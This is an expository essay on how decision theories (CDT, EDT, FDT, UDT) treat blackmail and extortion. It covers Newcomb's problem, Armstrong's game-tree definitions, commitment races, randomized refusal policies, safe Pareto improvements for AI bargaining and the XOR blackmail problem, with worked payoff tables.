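# Blackmail and extortion in decision theory: how an agent should respond to threats

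## What separates a threat from an offer

Extortion is an awkward case in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its goals and beliefs. An extortionist threatens to harm a target who refuses a demand, and the target has to decide whether to comply. Contributors to LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, and researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, have debated that decision since 2010. Many of them call any extortion "blackmail". The word ordinarily means extortion by a threat to reveal information, and the forum's index page, *Blackmail / Extortion* by Ravid and Raemon (2020), uses it that way.

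Once a credible threat has been made, paying is usually better than suffering the harm. But an agent known for paying attracts extortionists, and over time it may lose far more than it saved. Paul Christiano's *Implicit Extortion* (2018) accepts that the act of paying a committed extortionist typically has the best consequences, but that having a policy of paying is still "a bad mistake". A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation it might face, while an act is what it does in one of them.

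### Newcomb's problem and the rival theories

The same split appears in Newcomb's problem, which has no extortionist. The philosopher Robert Nozick published the problem in 1969, and Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) use it in *Functional Decision Theory* to introduce the theory they developed at MIRI. An agent may take two boxes or only box B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in box B only if she predicted that the agent would take box B alone. She has already left when the agent chooses.

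Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. Taking box A cannot change what is in box B, so the CDT agent takes both and typically gets $1,000. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news. If the agent takes only box B, there is a 99% chance that the million is there. The EDT agent therefore takes only box B, because the expected payoff is $990,000, compared with $11,000 for taking both.

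Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses the output of her decision procedure that leads to the best outcome, counting everything that depends on that procedure, including accurate predictions of her choice. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model of her to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which give the same answer to the same sum. The FDT agent therefore takes one box in Newcomb's problem, as an agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) does, but for a different reason, and in other cases the two choose differently. Suppose a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. An EDT agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. An FDT agent smokes because her decision has no effect on whether she has it.

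Updateless decision theory (UDT) is closely related to FDT. A UDT agent chooses the policy that looks best before she observes anything, then follows it whatever she observes. Logical decision theory (LDT) is the general term for FDT, UDT and similar theories.

A CDT agent can see the value of a good policy if it learns of the game early enough. It will sign a binding contract to take only box B if offered one before the predictor makes her forecast, because signing causes the million to be in the box. Signing is a precommitment, meaning that the agent fixes in advance, and visibly to others, what it will do later. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an FDT agent doesn't need the contract.

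An extortionist who studies his targets resembles the predictor in Newcomb's problem, because he threatens only the people he expects to pay. A CDT target who has received a credible threat treats it as settled, like the contents of the box, and pays. A UDT target typically refuses, which Christiano explains by a logical link from "I cave to extortion" to "I get extorted". Her choice is harder than the one in Newcomb's problem, where the agent never sees inside box B before choosing, because she has already received the threat and can see what she may lose by refusing.

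An agent must distinguish extortion from an ordinary offer. "Pay me $5 or I won't give you this hamburger", an example from the comments under Christiano's post, is a conditional proposal with a penalty for refusal. An agent that rejected every proposal of that form would be unable to buy anything.

### Armstrong's game tree

In *Extortion and Trade Negotiations* (2016), Stuart Armstrong used a game tree to try to distinguish threats from offers formally. The extortionist moves first, either letting the default happen or making a threat. If he makes a threat, the victim surrenders or resists. If she resists, he carries out the threat or backs down. Armstrong's default is what philosophers call the baseline, the outcome they compare a proposal with to decide whether it is a threat or an offer.

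Several conditions on the payoffs turn this tree into extortion. The victim's surrender must be the extortionist's best outcome, or he would have no reason to start, and it must be worse for the victim than the default. Carrying out the threat must be worse for the extortionist than both backing down and the default. It must also leave the victim worse off than the default, which is the condition Armstrong emphasizes. Each side in a trade negotiation also threatens to walk away, but walking away only returns the other side to the default.

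The numbers for the tree come from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on preventing threats that could lead to very large harms. Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money, and pressing it would cost her $500. She demands $1,000 from Bob in exchange for not pressing it.

| Outcome | Alice has | Bob has |
|---|---|---|
| Default: Alice makes no threat | $10,000 | $10,000 |
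| Bob surrenders | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Bob resists and Alice presses | $9,500 | $0 |
| Bob resists and Alice backs down | $10,000 | $10,000 |

The example meets all of Armstrong's conditions and shows the conflict between act and policy. Once Alice has made her demand, Bob does better to pay if he thinks the chance that she will press is above 10%, because his expected loss is then more than $1,000. But if Alice always carries out her threats, she gains $1,000 when a target pays and loses $500 when one refuses, so making threats is profitable only if more than a third of her targets pay. If Bob belongs to a population that she expects to pay less often than that, she has no incentive to threaten him, and he keeps his whole $10,000.

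If pressing the button earned Alice $500 instead of costing her $500, her proposal to refrain for $1,000 would change from a threat to an offer under one possible definition of the default. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests this definition, in which the default is whatever an agent would do if it were simply maximising its own utility. Alice would then press the button, leaving herself with $10,500 and Bob with nothing. Compared with that outcome, her proposal makes both of them better off. Many people would still call it extortion because she has no right to use the button in the first place.

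### Three other tests

A comment under *Implicit Extortion* proposes a test based on reputation. A demand is extortion if the target is worse off because others expect it to pay, and trade if the target is better off for that reason. The commenter reasons that a threat occurs only because its maker expects the target to respond to it, whereas rain falls whether or not people respond with umbrellas.

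Another test is whether carrying out the threat would leave the threatener worse off than if he had never made it. If not, he has only announced what he would do anyway. Armstrong included this among his conditions, and Nozick used a similar test in 1969 to separate threats from warnings. The course handout *Coercion: Nozick* (2026) discusses an employer who tells his staff that he will close the business if they vote for a union. He is threatening them if he would rather stay open, and warning them if he would prefer to close and speaks only to inform them. The disputed case is an employer who really would close but speaks up to sway the vote, whom the test also counts as giving a warning.

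Another test is whether the target would be better off if the other party had never existed. A reader of Armstrong's post put this in terms of regret, saying that anyone would regret meeting a man who creates a danger in order to sell relief from it, but not a trader who sells them something they badly need. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt had a similar idea earlier. According to *Coercion: Frankfurt* (2026), he wanted to replace Nozick's baseline, the normal course of events, with a "subtraction baseline".

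Armstrong gives two good cases for testing these. In one, a photographer takes pictures of an adulterous couple and sells them to the couple for a large sum. He may have gone looking for such couples, or caught this one by chance in a picture of other people. The other case comes from a comic story Armstrong posted in 2013 about a failed attempt to define blackmail. A Countess owns the left winged sandal of the god Hermes, which is nearly worthless without the right one. Her lover, the Baron, remembers seeing the right sandal in a shop they once visited together, and he sets off to buy it before she does so he can sell it to her at an inflated price.

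Two more cases came up in the LessWrong discussions. A mortgage lender will repossess a house if the borrower stops paying. An insurer and a protection racket both take money from people who fear fire, but the racketeer has to set a few fires, or at least show that he could.

If the baseline is what the other party would have done had payment been out of the question, the answers come out as follows.

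| Case | Is the carried-out threat worse for the target than the baseline? | Does the target gain from a name for refusing? | Does carrying it out cost the threatener? | Would the target be better off had the other party never existed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, if pressing costs her $500 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alice, if pressing earns her $500 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Photographer who seeks out couples only to sell to them | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
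| Photographer who caught them by chance and would publish anyway | No | No | No | Yes |
| Baron who buys the sandal to resell it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mortgage lender | No | No | No | No |
| Insurer | No | No | No | No |
| Protection racket | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Surprisingly, every test classifies the Baron as an extortionist, although buying something to resell it at a profit is ordinary commerce. He counts as one because the Countess knew the shop and would have bought the sandal herself. If she had never heard of the shop, he would be doing her a service.

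The regret test gives a different result from the other tests when someone has his own reason to do the harm. The couple would be happier if the accidental photographer had never been born. But he will publish whatever their reputation is, so an agent that refused on principle to deal with him would lose the chance to pay to prevent a harm that was coming anyway.

The cost test has a loophole. In the comments under Vladimir Nesov's *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* (2010), one reader imagines a man who enjoys blowing up cars and wants $10,000 to spare yours. He loses nothing by going ahead, yet this still looks like blackmail. Another reader adds that if targets pay such people, extortionists have a reason to make themselves sadistic so that their threats can pass for offers. Armstrong's photographer example has a market version of the same problem. Suppose no photographer looks for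 couples on purpose, but only those who happen to work near places where trysts occur make a profit, and the rest change jobs. Those who remain never meant to extort anybody, but the couples' payments keep them in business, and they would leave too if couples in general refused to pay. The reputation test catches this case if one applies it to couples as a group.

Hard bargaining also complicates the reputation test. A buyer gains from a reputation for refusing high prices, even though a shopkeeper who asks one is threatening only to keep his goods. Armstrong's Baron is an extreme case. He has a sandal made for 19.98 silver pieces, then publicly vows to accept no less than twenty for it and orders his Acolyte to kill his prize kangaroo if he fails to get that price. He would profit at 19.99, so the vow makes sense only as a way to force the Countess to pay more, and she would rather he hadn't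 made it. A demand with the marks of extortion can therefore be part of a sale that might benefit both sides. That may well be the correct description, but it means an agent has to judge each demand and can't sort its partners permanently into traders and extortionists.

Whether the mortgage lender's demand is a threat depends on when we start measuring the borrower's gains and losses. When the lender's letter arrives, "pay or lose the house" sounds like a threat, and the borrower would be glad if the lender disappeared. Before the loan, though, the borrower had no house to lose, and a borrower known for not repaying would not have got the loan.

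### Whose baseline?

People in real disputes seldom agree on what would have happened otherwise, or on whether that is the right comparison. Armstrong observes that during the Cuban missile crisis, the American default was a Cuba without nuclear missiles, while the Soviet default was that countries may station missiles on their allies' territory, as the United States was doing in Turkey. When management wants to cut pay, a union can point to the company's long-standing policy of decent wages, and management can reply that the default is a profitable company and the industry is in decline. A negotiator who says that he personally is content, but can't answer for his army, is trying to shift the default in his favour. Armstrong thinks that norms do much to set defaults, and that settling on some default matters more than settling on exactly the right one, since people can adjust once they know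 it.

Nozick met the same difficulty in "Coercion", another of his 1969 essays. He defined the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that those words have both a predictive and a moral sense. The two senses conflict in his best-known case. A slave owner beats his slave every morning, for reasons unrelated to the slave's behaviour, and one day proposes to skip the next beating if and only if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. According to Kiener's *Coercion*, Nozick resolves such conflicts by using whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave prefers a life without beatings, so the proposal is a threat.

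The rule can also favour the predictive baseline. *Coercive Wage Offers* (Zimmerman, 1981) recounts Nozick's case of a dealer who normally sells an addict a dose for $20 and now demands a disagreeable task as well. Morally, the dealer should supply nothing, but the addict prefers the usual deal, so the new terms are a threat. Frankfurt objected that a baseline built on what the proposer normally does can turn a mere price rise into coercion. Zimmerman wanted to replace the moral baseline with what the recipient could have had if the proposer had not interfered. An employer who offers a destitute islander a pittance is making an offer, but Zimmerman counts it as coercive if the employer has also stopped her from building a boat.

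These philosophers wanted to know when a person acts unfreely, and a moral baseline has some merit for that question. It is a poor guide to whether refusing benefits the slave. If the owner would have beaten him anyway, a reputation for refusing spares him nothing, and he may do better to accept the deal. If the owner began the daily beatings so that he could demand something for stopping them, a slave who would never accept such a deal might have escaped them. For a decision theorist, the two histories call for different responses, even though the proposal is morally a threat in both.

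### Nesov's doubt

Nesov questioned whether blackmail is a basic concept of decision theory. It might instead be a feeling, like taking offence, that happens to protect the people who have it. He starts from a definition much like Armstrong's, in which the blackmailer presents two options, both worse for the target than the default, and one of them better for the blackmailer. If the default were worse for the target than either option, this would be normal bargaining. But by the time the target is choosing, the default can no longer happen, so it is unclear why it should affect how the target treats the options that remain. Yet Nesov notes that without the default, abstaining from harm looks exactly like doing good, so not blowing up somebody's car would count as charity.

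The example of Alice and Bob supports his claim. Once she has threatened him, they hold $20,000 between them if they agree and $9,500 if they don't, so they are dividing a surplus of $10,500, like any buyer and seller. *Factors of extortion scenarios* also treats the payoff structure of extortion as equivalent to bargaining over gains from trade. Nesov hypothesizes that people's minds reach the verdict "do not cooperate" by routes they don't understand, and that "blackmail" is what this verdict feels like from the inside. If he is right, the advice not to respond to blackmail leaves people to judge largely by intuition what counts as blackmail.

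Commenters under Nesov's post replied that the impossible outcome matters because a different policy would have brought it about. A convincing precommitment to refuse would have kept the blackmailer away. One commenter argued that cooperating with a blackmailer encourages people to dig up dirt or kidnap relatives, while cooperating with a trader encourages them to acquire goods others might want. On this view, a threat differs from an offer in what the target wants the other party to do beforehand. This is the reputation test again, and it needs no agreed default.

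Judging a proposal against a default requires knowing what the other party would have done had the target been a different sort of agent. One commenter proposed that the default be whatever the other party would do if he thought the target could not respond to incentives. By that standard, a passer-by who wants $1,000 to pull a drowning child from a pond is a blackmailer if he would otherwise have saved the child for nothing, and a trader if he would have walked on. The reply was that an agent incapable of responding to incentives is not well defined, since nobody has said what it does respond to. The difficulty is worse for theories like updateless decision theory (UDT), where the right act can depend on how one reasons about situations that are logically impossible given what the agent's procedure actually outputs. The discussion under Nesov's post did not settle where the standards for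 such reasoning should come from.

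## Committing to a threat and committing to refuse

What an extortionist does depends on how he expects his target to respond, and her response depends on what she expects him to do. Stuart Armstrong's *The Blackmail Equation* (2010) tries to resolve this circularity. It describes a model that Eliezer Yudkowsky presented at a workshop of the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI). The characters are the Baron and Countess who would later appear in the sandal example. They have had an affair, and the Baron wants money to keep quiet about it.

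### The Baron's four tactics

Exposure costs each of them 100. If the Countess pays, 10 passes from her to him.

| | Countess pays | Countess doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| Baron reveals the affair | Baron −90, Countess −110 | Baron −100, Countess −100 |
| Baron stays silent | Baron 10, Countess −10 | Baron 0, Countess 0 |

The Baron acts after the Countess and can make his action depend on hers, so he has four tactics. For each tactic, he assumes that she will recognise it, take it as fixed and choose her best response. The last column gives the results against a Countess who never pays, whatever he does. The Baron's payoff comes first in each pair.

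| Tactic | If she pays | If she doesn't | Result if she takes his tactic as fixed | Result if she never pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-blackmail | Reveal | Silent | She doesn't pay: (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Blabbermouth | Reveal | Reveal | She doesn't pay: (−100, −100) | (−100, −100) |
| Not-a-word | Silent | Silent | She doesn't pay: (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Blackmail | Silent | Reveal | She pays: (10, −10) | (−100, −100) |

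If she takes the Baron's tactic as fixed, blackmail is his best choice, because she would rather pay and lose 10 than refuse and lose 100. He never has to reveal anything, so how much revealing would hurt him doesn't matter. Armstrong points out that the Baron could add a promise to burn down his own palace and kill his dogs. But if she never pays, he loses 100 by blackmailing her and does better to keep quiet.

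Yudkowsky calls the Baron's advantage a "superior epistemic vantage". He has it only if the two can read each other's source code, the instructions that determine what each will do. The Countess can only pay or not pay, while the Baron can choose a tactic that depends on what she does. She must also treat his tactic as a fact she can't influence, and he must know that she does. Armstrong writes both characters as short programs. The Baron's program runs the Countess's once for each tactic and keeps the tactic with the best result for him. Hers runs his only until it finds his tactic, so the two don't simulate each other forever, and then picks the reply that is better for her. Newcomb's predictor is in the Baron's position too, since her rule for filling the box depends on the agent's choice and the agent takes the rule as given.

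Two agents can't hold this position over each other, because each would have to treat the other's tactic as fixed while making its own tactic depend on the other's. But a third party may hold it over the Baron. In Armstrong's example, the Countess has a brother, the Archduke, who promises to shoot the Baron if he blackmails her. If the Baron treats that promise as fixed, he leaves her alone.

An early version of the post said that the Countess could not climb out of her inferior position. Yudkowsky objected in the comments that the workshop had concluded only that "a Countess designed a particular way can be blackmailed". In his view, she could simply decide not to pay. Armstrong answered that he had meant only that a Countess who treats the Baron's tactic as fixed can't also stop treating it that way. Another commenter thought "epistemic" was the wrong word, and that seems right. The Countess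 predicts the Baron correctly, but she is vulnerable because he knows she always gives the best reply to what she predicts.

Yudkowsky said the most likely resolution was to "respond to offers, not to threats". Commenters noted that nobody yet had a decision theory that reliably did this.

### Who commits first?

The Countess might try to commit before the Baron does by vowing never to pay. One commenter on *The Blackmail Equation* argued that whoever precommits first wins. If the Baron has already bound himself, her vow comes too late, because she will expect him to carry out the threat anyway. Another replied that there is no "first" between agents who can read each other's source code. An agent's code already determines what it will do in every situation, so precommitting can only inform the other party. On this view, a Countess who would refuse if the Baron threatened her was committed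 all along, even if she had never thought about blackmail.

Much of this disagreement turned out to be about words. A person can vow not to pay this particular Baron only once she sees the danger coming, and the timing of that vow may matter. But if she already had a general policy of not paying before she and the Baron had heard of each other, nobody in the discussion thought it was important exactly how long she had held it.

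The Baron can have a general policy too. In a case from a later LessWrong discussion, nobody can break a hypnotic suggestion, and a newly elected mayor has many dark secrets. He broadcasts a session in which a hypnotist makes him unable to give in to blackmail, and the blackmailers lose interest. Every new mayor copies him. Then, on election night, the local crime boss sends the next winner a video of himself being hypnotized to blackmail the new mayor even if she can't give in. If she now had herself hypnotized, she would only guarantee that her secrets come out.

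One reply to this puzzle reduces it to two programs that each print 0 or 1. "Always threaten" and "never give in" are then the same kind of rule, so swapping the labels turns any general proof that targets win into a proof that threateners win. If each program first computes what the other would print, neither finishes. Any protection for a target must therefore come from the details of her situation.

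LessWrong writers call this scramble a commitment race. The danger is that both sides may commit before either sees what the other has done. An example comes from DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between AI systems. Two AI systems can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. Verifying the other's commitment takes time, so both may lock in 60% before discovering that their demands conflict. Either could promise to back down if the demands were incompatible, but that would give the other a reason to demand more.

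### Paying some of the time

A target who refuses every threat suffers badly whenever someone threatens her despite her policy. In *planecrash*, a work of online fiction, Yudkowsky describes a less harmful policy, in which the target gives in at random, with a probability just low enough that threatening her isn't worthwhile.

Children in the story learn it from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide something and the other accepts the division or leaves both with nothing. Suppose they are dividing $10 and five each would be fair. A responder who rejects anything below five gives the proposer a good reason to offer five, but she gets nothing when he offers four. If she instead accepts four with probability *p*, he keeps six when she accepts and so averages 6*p*, which is less than the five he would get from a fair offer as long as *p* is below 5/6. She therefore accepts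 just under five times in six and averages about $3.33. If he offers one and tries to keep nine, she accepts with a probability just under 5/9. The older children in the story insist that this isn't retaliation. A low offer may be an honest mistake about what is fair, and the responder refuses only as often as she must to make lowballing unprofitable.

Advocates have extended the policy to threats, using the game of Chicken. Two drivers head straight for each other. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 5. Both get 0 if both swerve, and −100 if they crash. They could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which is worth 2 to each on average. If one driver commits to going straight and the other swerves with probability *p*, the committed driver expects 5*p* − 100(1 − *p*), which is less than 2 when *p* is below about 97.1%. By swerving 97% of the time, the second driver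 makes the commitment slightly worse for the first driver than the coin toss. She loses about 4 on average against a committed driver, compared with 100 if she never swerved.

The same calculation works for the Countess. If she pays with probability *p*, the Baron expects 10*p* − 100(1 − *p*) from blackmail, so he profits only if *p* is above 10/11, or about 91%. If he knows her policy, paying slightly less often than that deters him as surely as always refusing. If he threatens her anyway, she loses about 18 on average, which is more than the 10 she would lose by always paying but far less than the 100 she would lose by always refusing.

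What the Baron adds to his threat to make it worse now matters too. If burning the palace raised his loss from carrying out the threat to 1,000, he would need her to pay more than 99% of the time to come out ahead. In Armstrong's model the extra loss didn't matter because she never refused.

The Countess still needs the resolve that a flat refusal takes, but less often. When the roll means she should refuse, she can save 90 by giving in instead, and if the Baron expects her to do that, he has no reason to believe she will follow the dice.

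The responder in an ultimatum game also has to decide how to handle haggling if the proposer can improve his offer after a rejection. If she judges each offer separately, he can start at a dollar and work his way up, without ever having to go above the fair split. If she accepts nothing less than a fair offer after the first rejection, he can open by demanding nine dollars, get it about half the time and settle for five otherwise, for an average of about seven. Advocates suggest rejecting all the early offers and using the dice only on his last one. But people sometimes improve an offer because they have learned something new, and it is hard to let them do so without also rewarding those who deliberately started low.

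### When the threatener's costs or motives are unclear

The 10/11 figure depends on the Countess knowing how much the Baron would lose by exposing her. If he would lose only 5, he profits from blackmail whenever she gives in more than a third of the time, and if she pays 90% of the time, his average profit is 8.5. The advice for a target who knows nothing about the blackmailer's payoffs is never to give in, which brings back the full loss from refusing.

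People may also disagree about what is fair. Suppose two players are dividing $10 and each sincerely believes that he deserves $8. When one demands $8, the other must reject the demand more than three-quarters of the time to keep the first player's average gain just under $2. They would do better if they revised their ideas of fairness after many rejections. But a player who is known to do this gives others a reason to keep rejecting his offers until he changes his mind.

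An opponent that doesn't respond to incentives at all, often called a stone in discussions of the problem, is harder to deal with. People swerve to avoid a boulder rolling down a hill because refusing to swerve wouldn't change its path. An extortionist therefore has a reason to appear equally unresponsive, or to send a representative who can't respond, such as a customer service agent with no authority to grant a refund and orders never to escalate the complaint.

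Advocates reply that the right response depends on how the stone got there. The agent should swerve for a boulder that nature set rolling, but if somebody pushed it in the hope that she would swerve, she should treat it as a threat from that person. A commenter had already suggested something like this for the Countess in 2010. She would pay only those who would blackmail her even if she were certain to refuse, and who had not made themselves that way on purpose. If the stone's payoffs are known, the agent can also use the dice without knowing its history. In the ultimatum game, she would accept the demand of a rock with "$9" painted on it less than five times in nine, so the rock's average payoff would be under $5.

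These answers are reasonable when the target can tell a natural boulder from a disguised one, or at least knows who stands to gain. Otherwise, she must weigh the harm of ignoring natural boulders against the harm of attracting disguised ones, which requires probabilities that a policy for threats doesn't provide.

The answers also don't follow from a worked-out theory. Critics have asked for a formal version of logical decision theory (LDT) that could be used to derive the acceptance probabilities, and one of them recalled Yudkowsky calling this an open problem. For now, the policy is a proposal about what an LDT agent would do. Its arithmetic is correct once the fair outcome and the payoffs are given.

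### The threatener's side of the argument

Even with known payoffs, the dice deter the Baron only if he takes them into account. The Countess benefits from sticking to her policy whatever he has committed to, because he then has no reason to commit, but he also benefits from threatening whatever her policy is, because she then has a reason to pay. DiGiovanni argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) that updateless decision theory (UDT) doesn't remove this difficulty. A UDT agent can plan for every contingency in advance but may still want to limit how much its decisions depend on the other agent's.

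He explains why in *Taboo "equilibrium"* (2026). Alice and Bob will each choose a program to bargain for them over some resource, and Bob could avoid a clash by reading Alice's program first. Knowing this, Alice can add a clause that demands more if Bob has looked, since anyone who looks probably intends to accommodate her. Bob may then prefer to choose without looking and risk a conflict. He could instead write a program that lowers its demands whenever their demands conflict, but Alice can add a clause against that too. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), DiGiovanni adds that Alice might deliberately stop receiving news of Bob's commitments, to show him that they can't influence her, and Bob might do the same.

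The usual reply is that a Baron who threatens a well-designed Countess would have done better to leave her alone. This is true once he knows her policy, but he may have committed to the threat earlier, based on a guess about it. If he thought there was a 95% chance that she always pays and a 5% chance that she never does, he expected to gain 4.5 from the threat. More generally, DiGiovanni points out that both sides can think a conflict is worth risking and regret it afterwards.

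Another reply is that very capable agents would reason similarly, so an agent that settled on a fair demand could expect its counterpart to do the same. DiGiovanni doubts that this is guaranteed, because two agents may share a decision theory and still differ in how they model the situation, what evidence they notice and what shortcuts they take. Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) discusses Yudkowsky's broader view that superintelligences will be clever enough to avoid commitment races. Soto accepts that they will probably solve many problems that look impossible to us, but he doesn't think we can safely infer that they will solve this one. A UDT agent's policy rests on its earliest beliefs, which in a complicated world may be wrong about the agents it will have to deal with.

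None of this gives the threatener an advantage. If the two sides' positions are alike, neither can count on the other backing down. Some circumstances may also favour targets, who could agree among themselves to refuse. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, but he rejects the confidence that decision theory alone will ensure this. On the arguments so far, he has the better case.

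### Making a carried-out threat less harmful

If some threateners will go ahead whatever the target's policy is, both sides could gain by making the result less destructive. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) proposes a way to do this when players delegate a game to representatives and can change the representatives' instructions. A safe Pareto improvement changes how the parties bargain so that all of them are at least as well off as before, whatever strategies they started with, and it doesn't require them to agree on what is fair.

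One example is a surrogate goal. Suppose the Countess has a steward act for her, and makes him mind the Baron burning one of the Baron's own paintings slightly more than he minds exposure of the affair. The painting is worth a little less than 100 to the Baron, so he would rather threaten to burn it than to reveal the affair. The steward pays exactly as often as he would have paid to keep the secret. If he refuses, the Baron burns his own painting, which the Countess never cared about. The Baron loses almost as much by carrying out this threat as he would have by revealing the affair, so he is hardly more tempted to make it.

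Another kind, renegotiation, leaves both sides' demands unchanged but adds a fallback. If the demands clash, each side proposes a less destructive outcome, and they take it if the proposals match. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that rivals on the brink of war might agree to honour the result of a simulated war instead. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, identify conditions under which each agent would choose to renegotiate this way, with a fallback that leaves nobody worse off than if they had given the other side everything it asked for. For the Countess, the fallback might be to throw the money into the river. She would lose 10, the Baron would gain nothing and the affair would stay secret.

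That is much better for both than exposure, but it also means the Baron risks nothing by making a threat. Blackmail used to be profitable only if she paid more than ten times in eleven. With the river as a fallback, any chance of payment makes it worth trying. The Countess should therefore accept the scheme only if he would have threatened her without it. The Center's researchers are considering two ways to state that requirement. "Participation independence" requires his demands to be the same as if she had not taken part, while "foreknowledge independence" requires them to be the same as if he had known beforehand that she would not take part. A Baron who threatens everybody because he expects most of them to accept the fallback passes the first test but fails the second, which suggests that the Countess should insist on the second, stricter one.

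The Center's agenda, published in April 2026, treats the choice between these requirements as an open question. It also lists the assumptions behind the 2025 result: the agents commit independently, they can verify how each other's programs would have behaved in other circumstances, and they don't expect those who opt out to punish those who take part. One of the paper's algorithms also needs reworking because it offers the fallback unconditionally, so an opponent risks little by demanding more.

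## XOR blackmail and mechanical blackmail

In two problems from MIRI, a predictor who follows a fixed rule takes the Baron's place, so only the target has a decision to make. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) contains early versions of both. In its Evidential Blackmail problem, an artificial agent that plays the stock market thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who has the agent's source code and can predict it perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal. He asks the agent for $100 million if there is no scandal and he predicts that it will pay, or if there is a scandal and he predicts that it won't. He explains this rule in his message but doesn't reveal which of the two cases holds.

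An agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) pays. Given the message, paying means there is no scandal and the agent loses $100 million, while refusing means there is a scandal and the agent loses $150 million. But paying can't undo a scandal. Before any message arrives, an agent that would pay expects to lose $100.2 million, and one that would refuse expects to lose $0.6 million.

### The termite letter

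The better-known version is about a homeowner. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, call it XOR blackmail, after the logical operation "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. The owner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy but honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He sends her a letter if and only if exactly one of these is the case:

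- The house has no termites, and she will pay him $1,000 on receiving the letter.
- The house has termites, and she will not pay him on receiving the letter.

The letter tells her the rule. If the predictor never errs, there are four cases.

| | She would pay | She would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Termites | No letter; she loses $1,000,000 | Letter; she loses $1,000,000 |
| No termites | Letter; she loses $1,000 | No letter; she loses nothing |

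If the chance of termites is *p*, a payer expects to lose 1,000,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*), and a refuser expects to lose 1,000,000*p*. When *p* is 1%, the payer expects to lose $10,990 and the refuser $10,000. The payer's expected loss is higher unless termites are certain.

An EDT owner still pays once she has the letter. Given the letter, paying implies that she has no termites, and refusing implies that she does. She would much rather learn that she is losing $1,000 than $1,000,000.

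Agents following causal decision theory (CDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) both refuse to pay, but for different reasons. The CDT owner reasons that paying would cost her $1,000 and have no effect on the termites. The FDT owner reasons that if her decision procedure gave a different answer, the predictor would have foreseen it. A different answer would therefore change in which cases she gets a letter, but not whether she has termites.

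Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference by asking the CDT owner and the FDT owner, after each has refused to pay and found termites, what would have happened if she had paid. The CDT owner replies that she would still have received the letter and would have lost another $1,000, which implies that a predictor she knows to be infallible would have made a mistake. The FDT owner replies that the letter would never have come. The CDT owner's odd answer does her no harm here, but the same way of imagining alternatives costs her the million dollars in Newcomb's problem.

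In MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an anonymous correspondent suggests to Soares that refusing is the best strategy at the start, but paying is best for someone who will receive the letter. Soares disagrees because the owner's choice determines which column of the table describes her, but termites are equally likely in both. Paying the $1,000 only makes the letter come when the house is sound instead of when it is infested. He therefore thinks she should weigh the two columns using the original chance of termites, even while holding the letter.

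Soares adds that the problem doesn't need a perfect predictor. Suppose the chance of termites is 1% and the predictor is right 99% of the time about both payers and refusers. For an owner holding the letter, the chance of termites is about 0.01% if she pays and 50% if she refuses, so under EDT she should still pay. If the predictor is right only 51% of the time, the difference is less than a tenth of a percentage point, and she should pay only if termites would cost her more than about $1.26 million.

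### Two attempts to rescue EDT

Philosophers have long accused EDT of recommending what David Lewis called "an irrational policy of managing the news". The usual example was the smoking lesion, but defenders of EDT have a good answer to it, the tickle defence. Ellery Eells argued that a lesion can influence a choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires, and that she can notice these before she acts. Once she has felt the urge to smoke, she already has evidence of the lesion, and smoking adds no more, so she may as well smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this defence and recommend that philosophers abandon the smoking lesion.

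They argue that even perfect self-knowledge wouldn't stop an EDT owner from paying when she gets the termite letter, because the letter links the termites to what she actually does, not to an urge she might notice beforehand. Even if she feels sure that the predictor expected her to pay, when she imagines refusing, she must also imagine that he foresaw it, because he never errs. In that case, the letter would mean that her house has termites.

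The other attempted rescue is Richard Jeffrey's ratification, which says an agent should choose only an act that would still look best to her once she was sure she would choose it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that paying passes this test, because an owner who is sure she will pay believes her house is sound and still thinks that refusing would be a sign of termites. They think the only way to stop her from paying is to make her so certain she won't pay that she can't even consider it, but then someone else has already worked out the right answer for her.

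Both replies rely on the predictor being infallible, which Yudkowsky and Soares assume for simplicity. If he can err, and he judges her only by inclinations that she can also detect, the tickle defence works again. Once she knew her inclinations, she would learn nothing more about his prediction from her act, so she would have no reason to pay.

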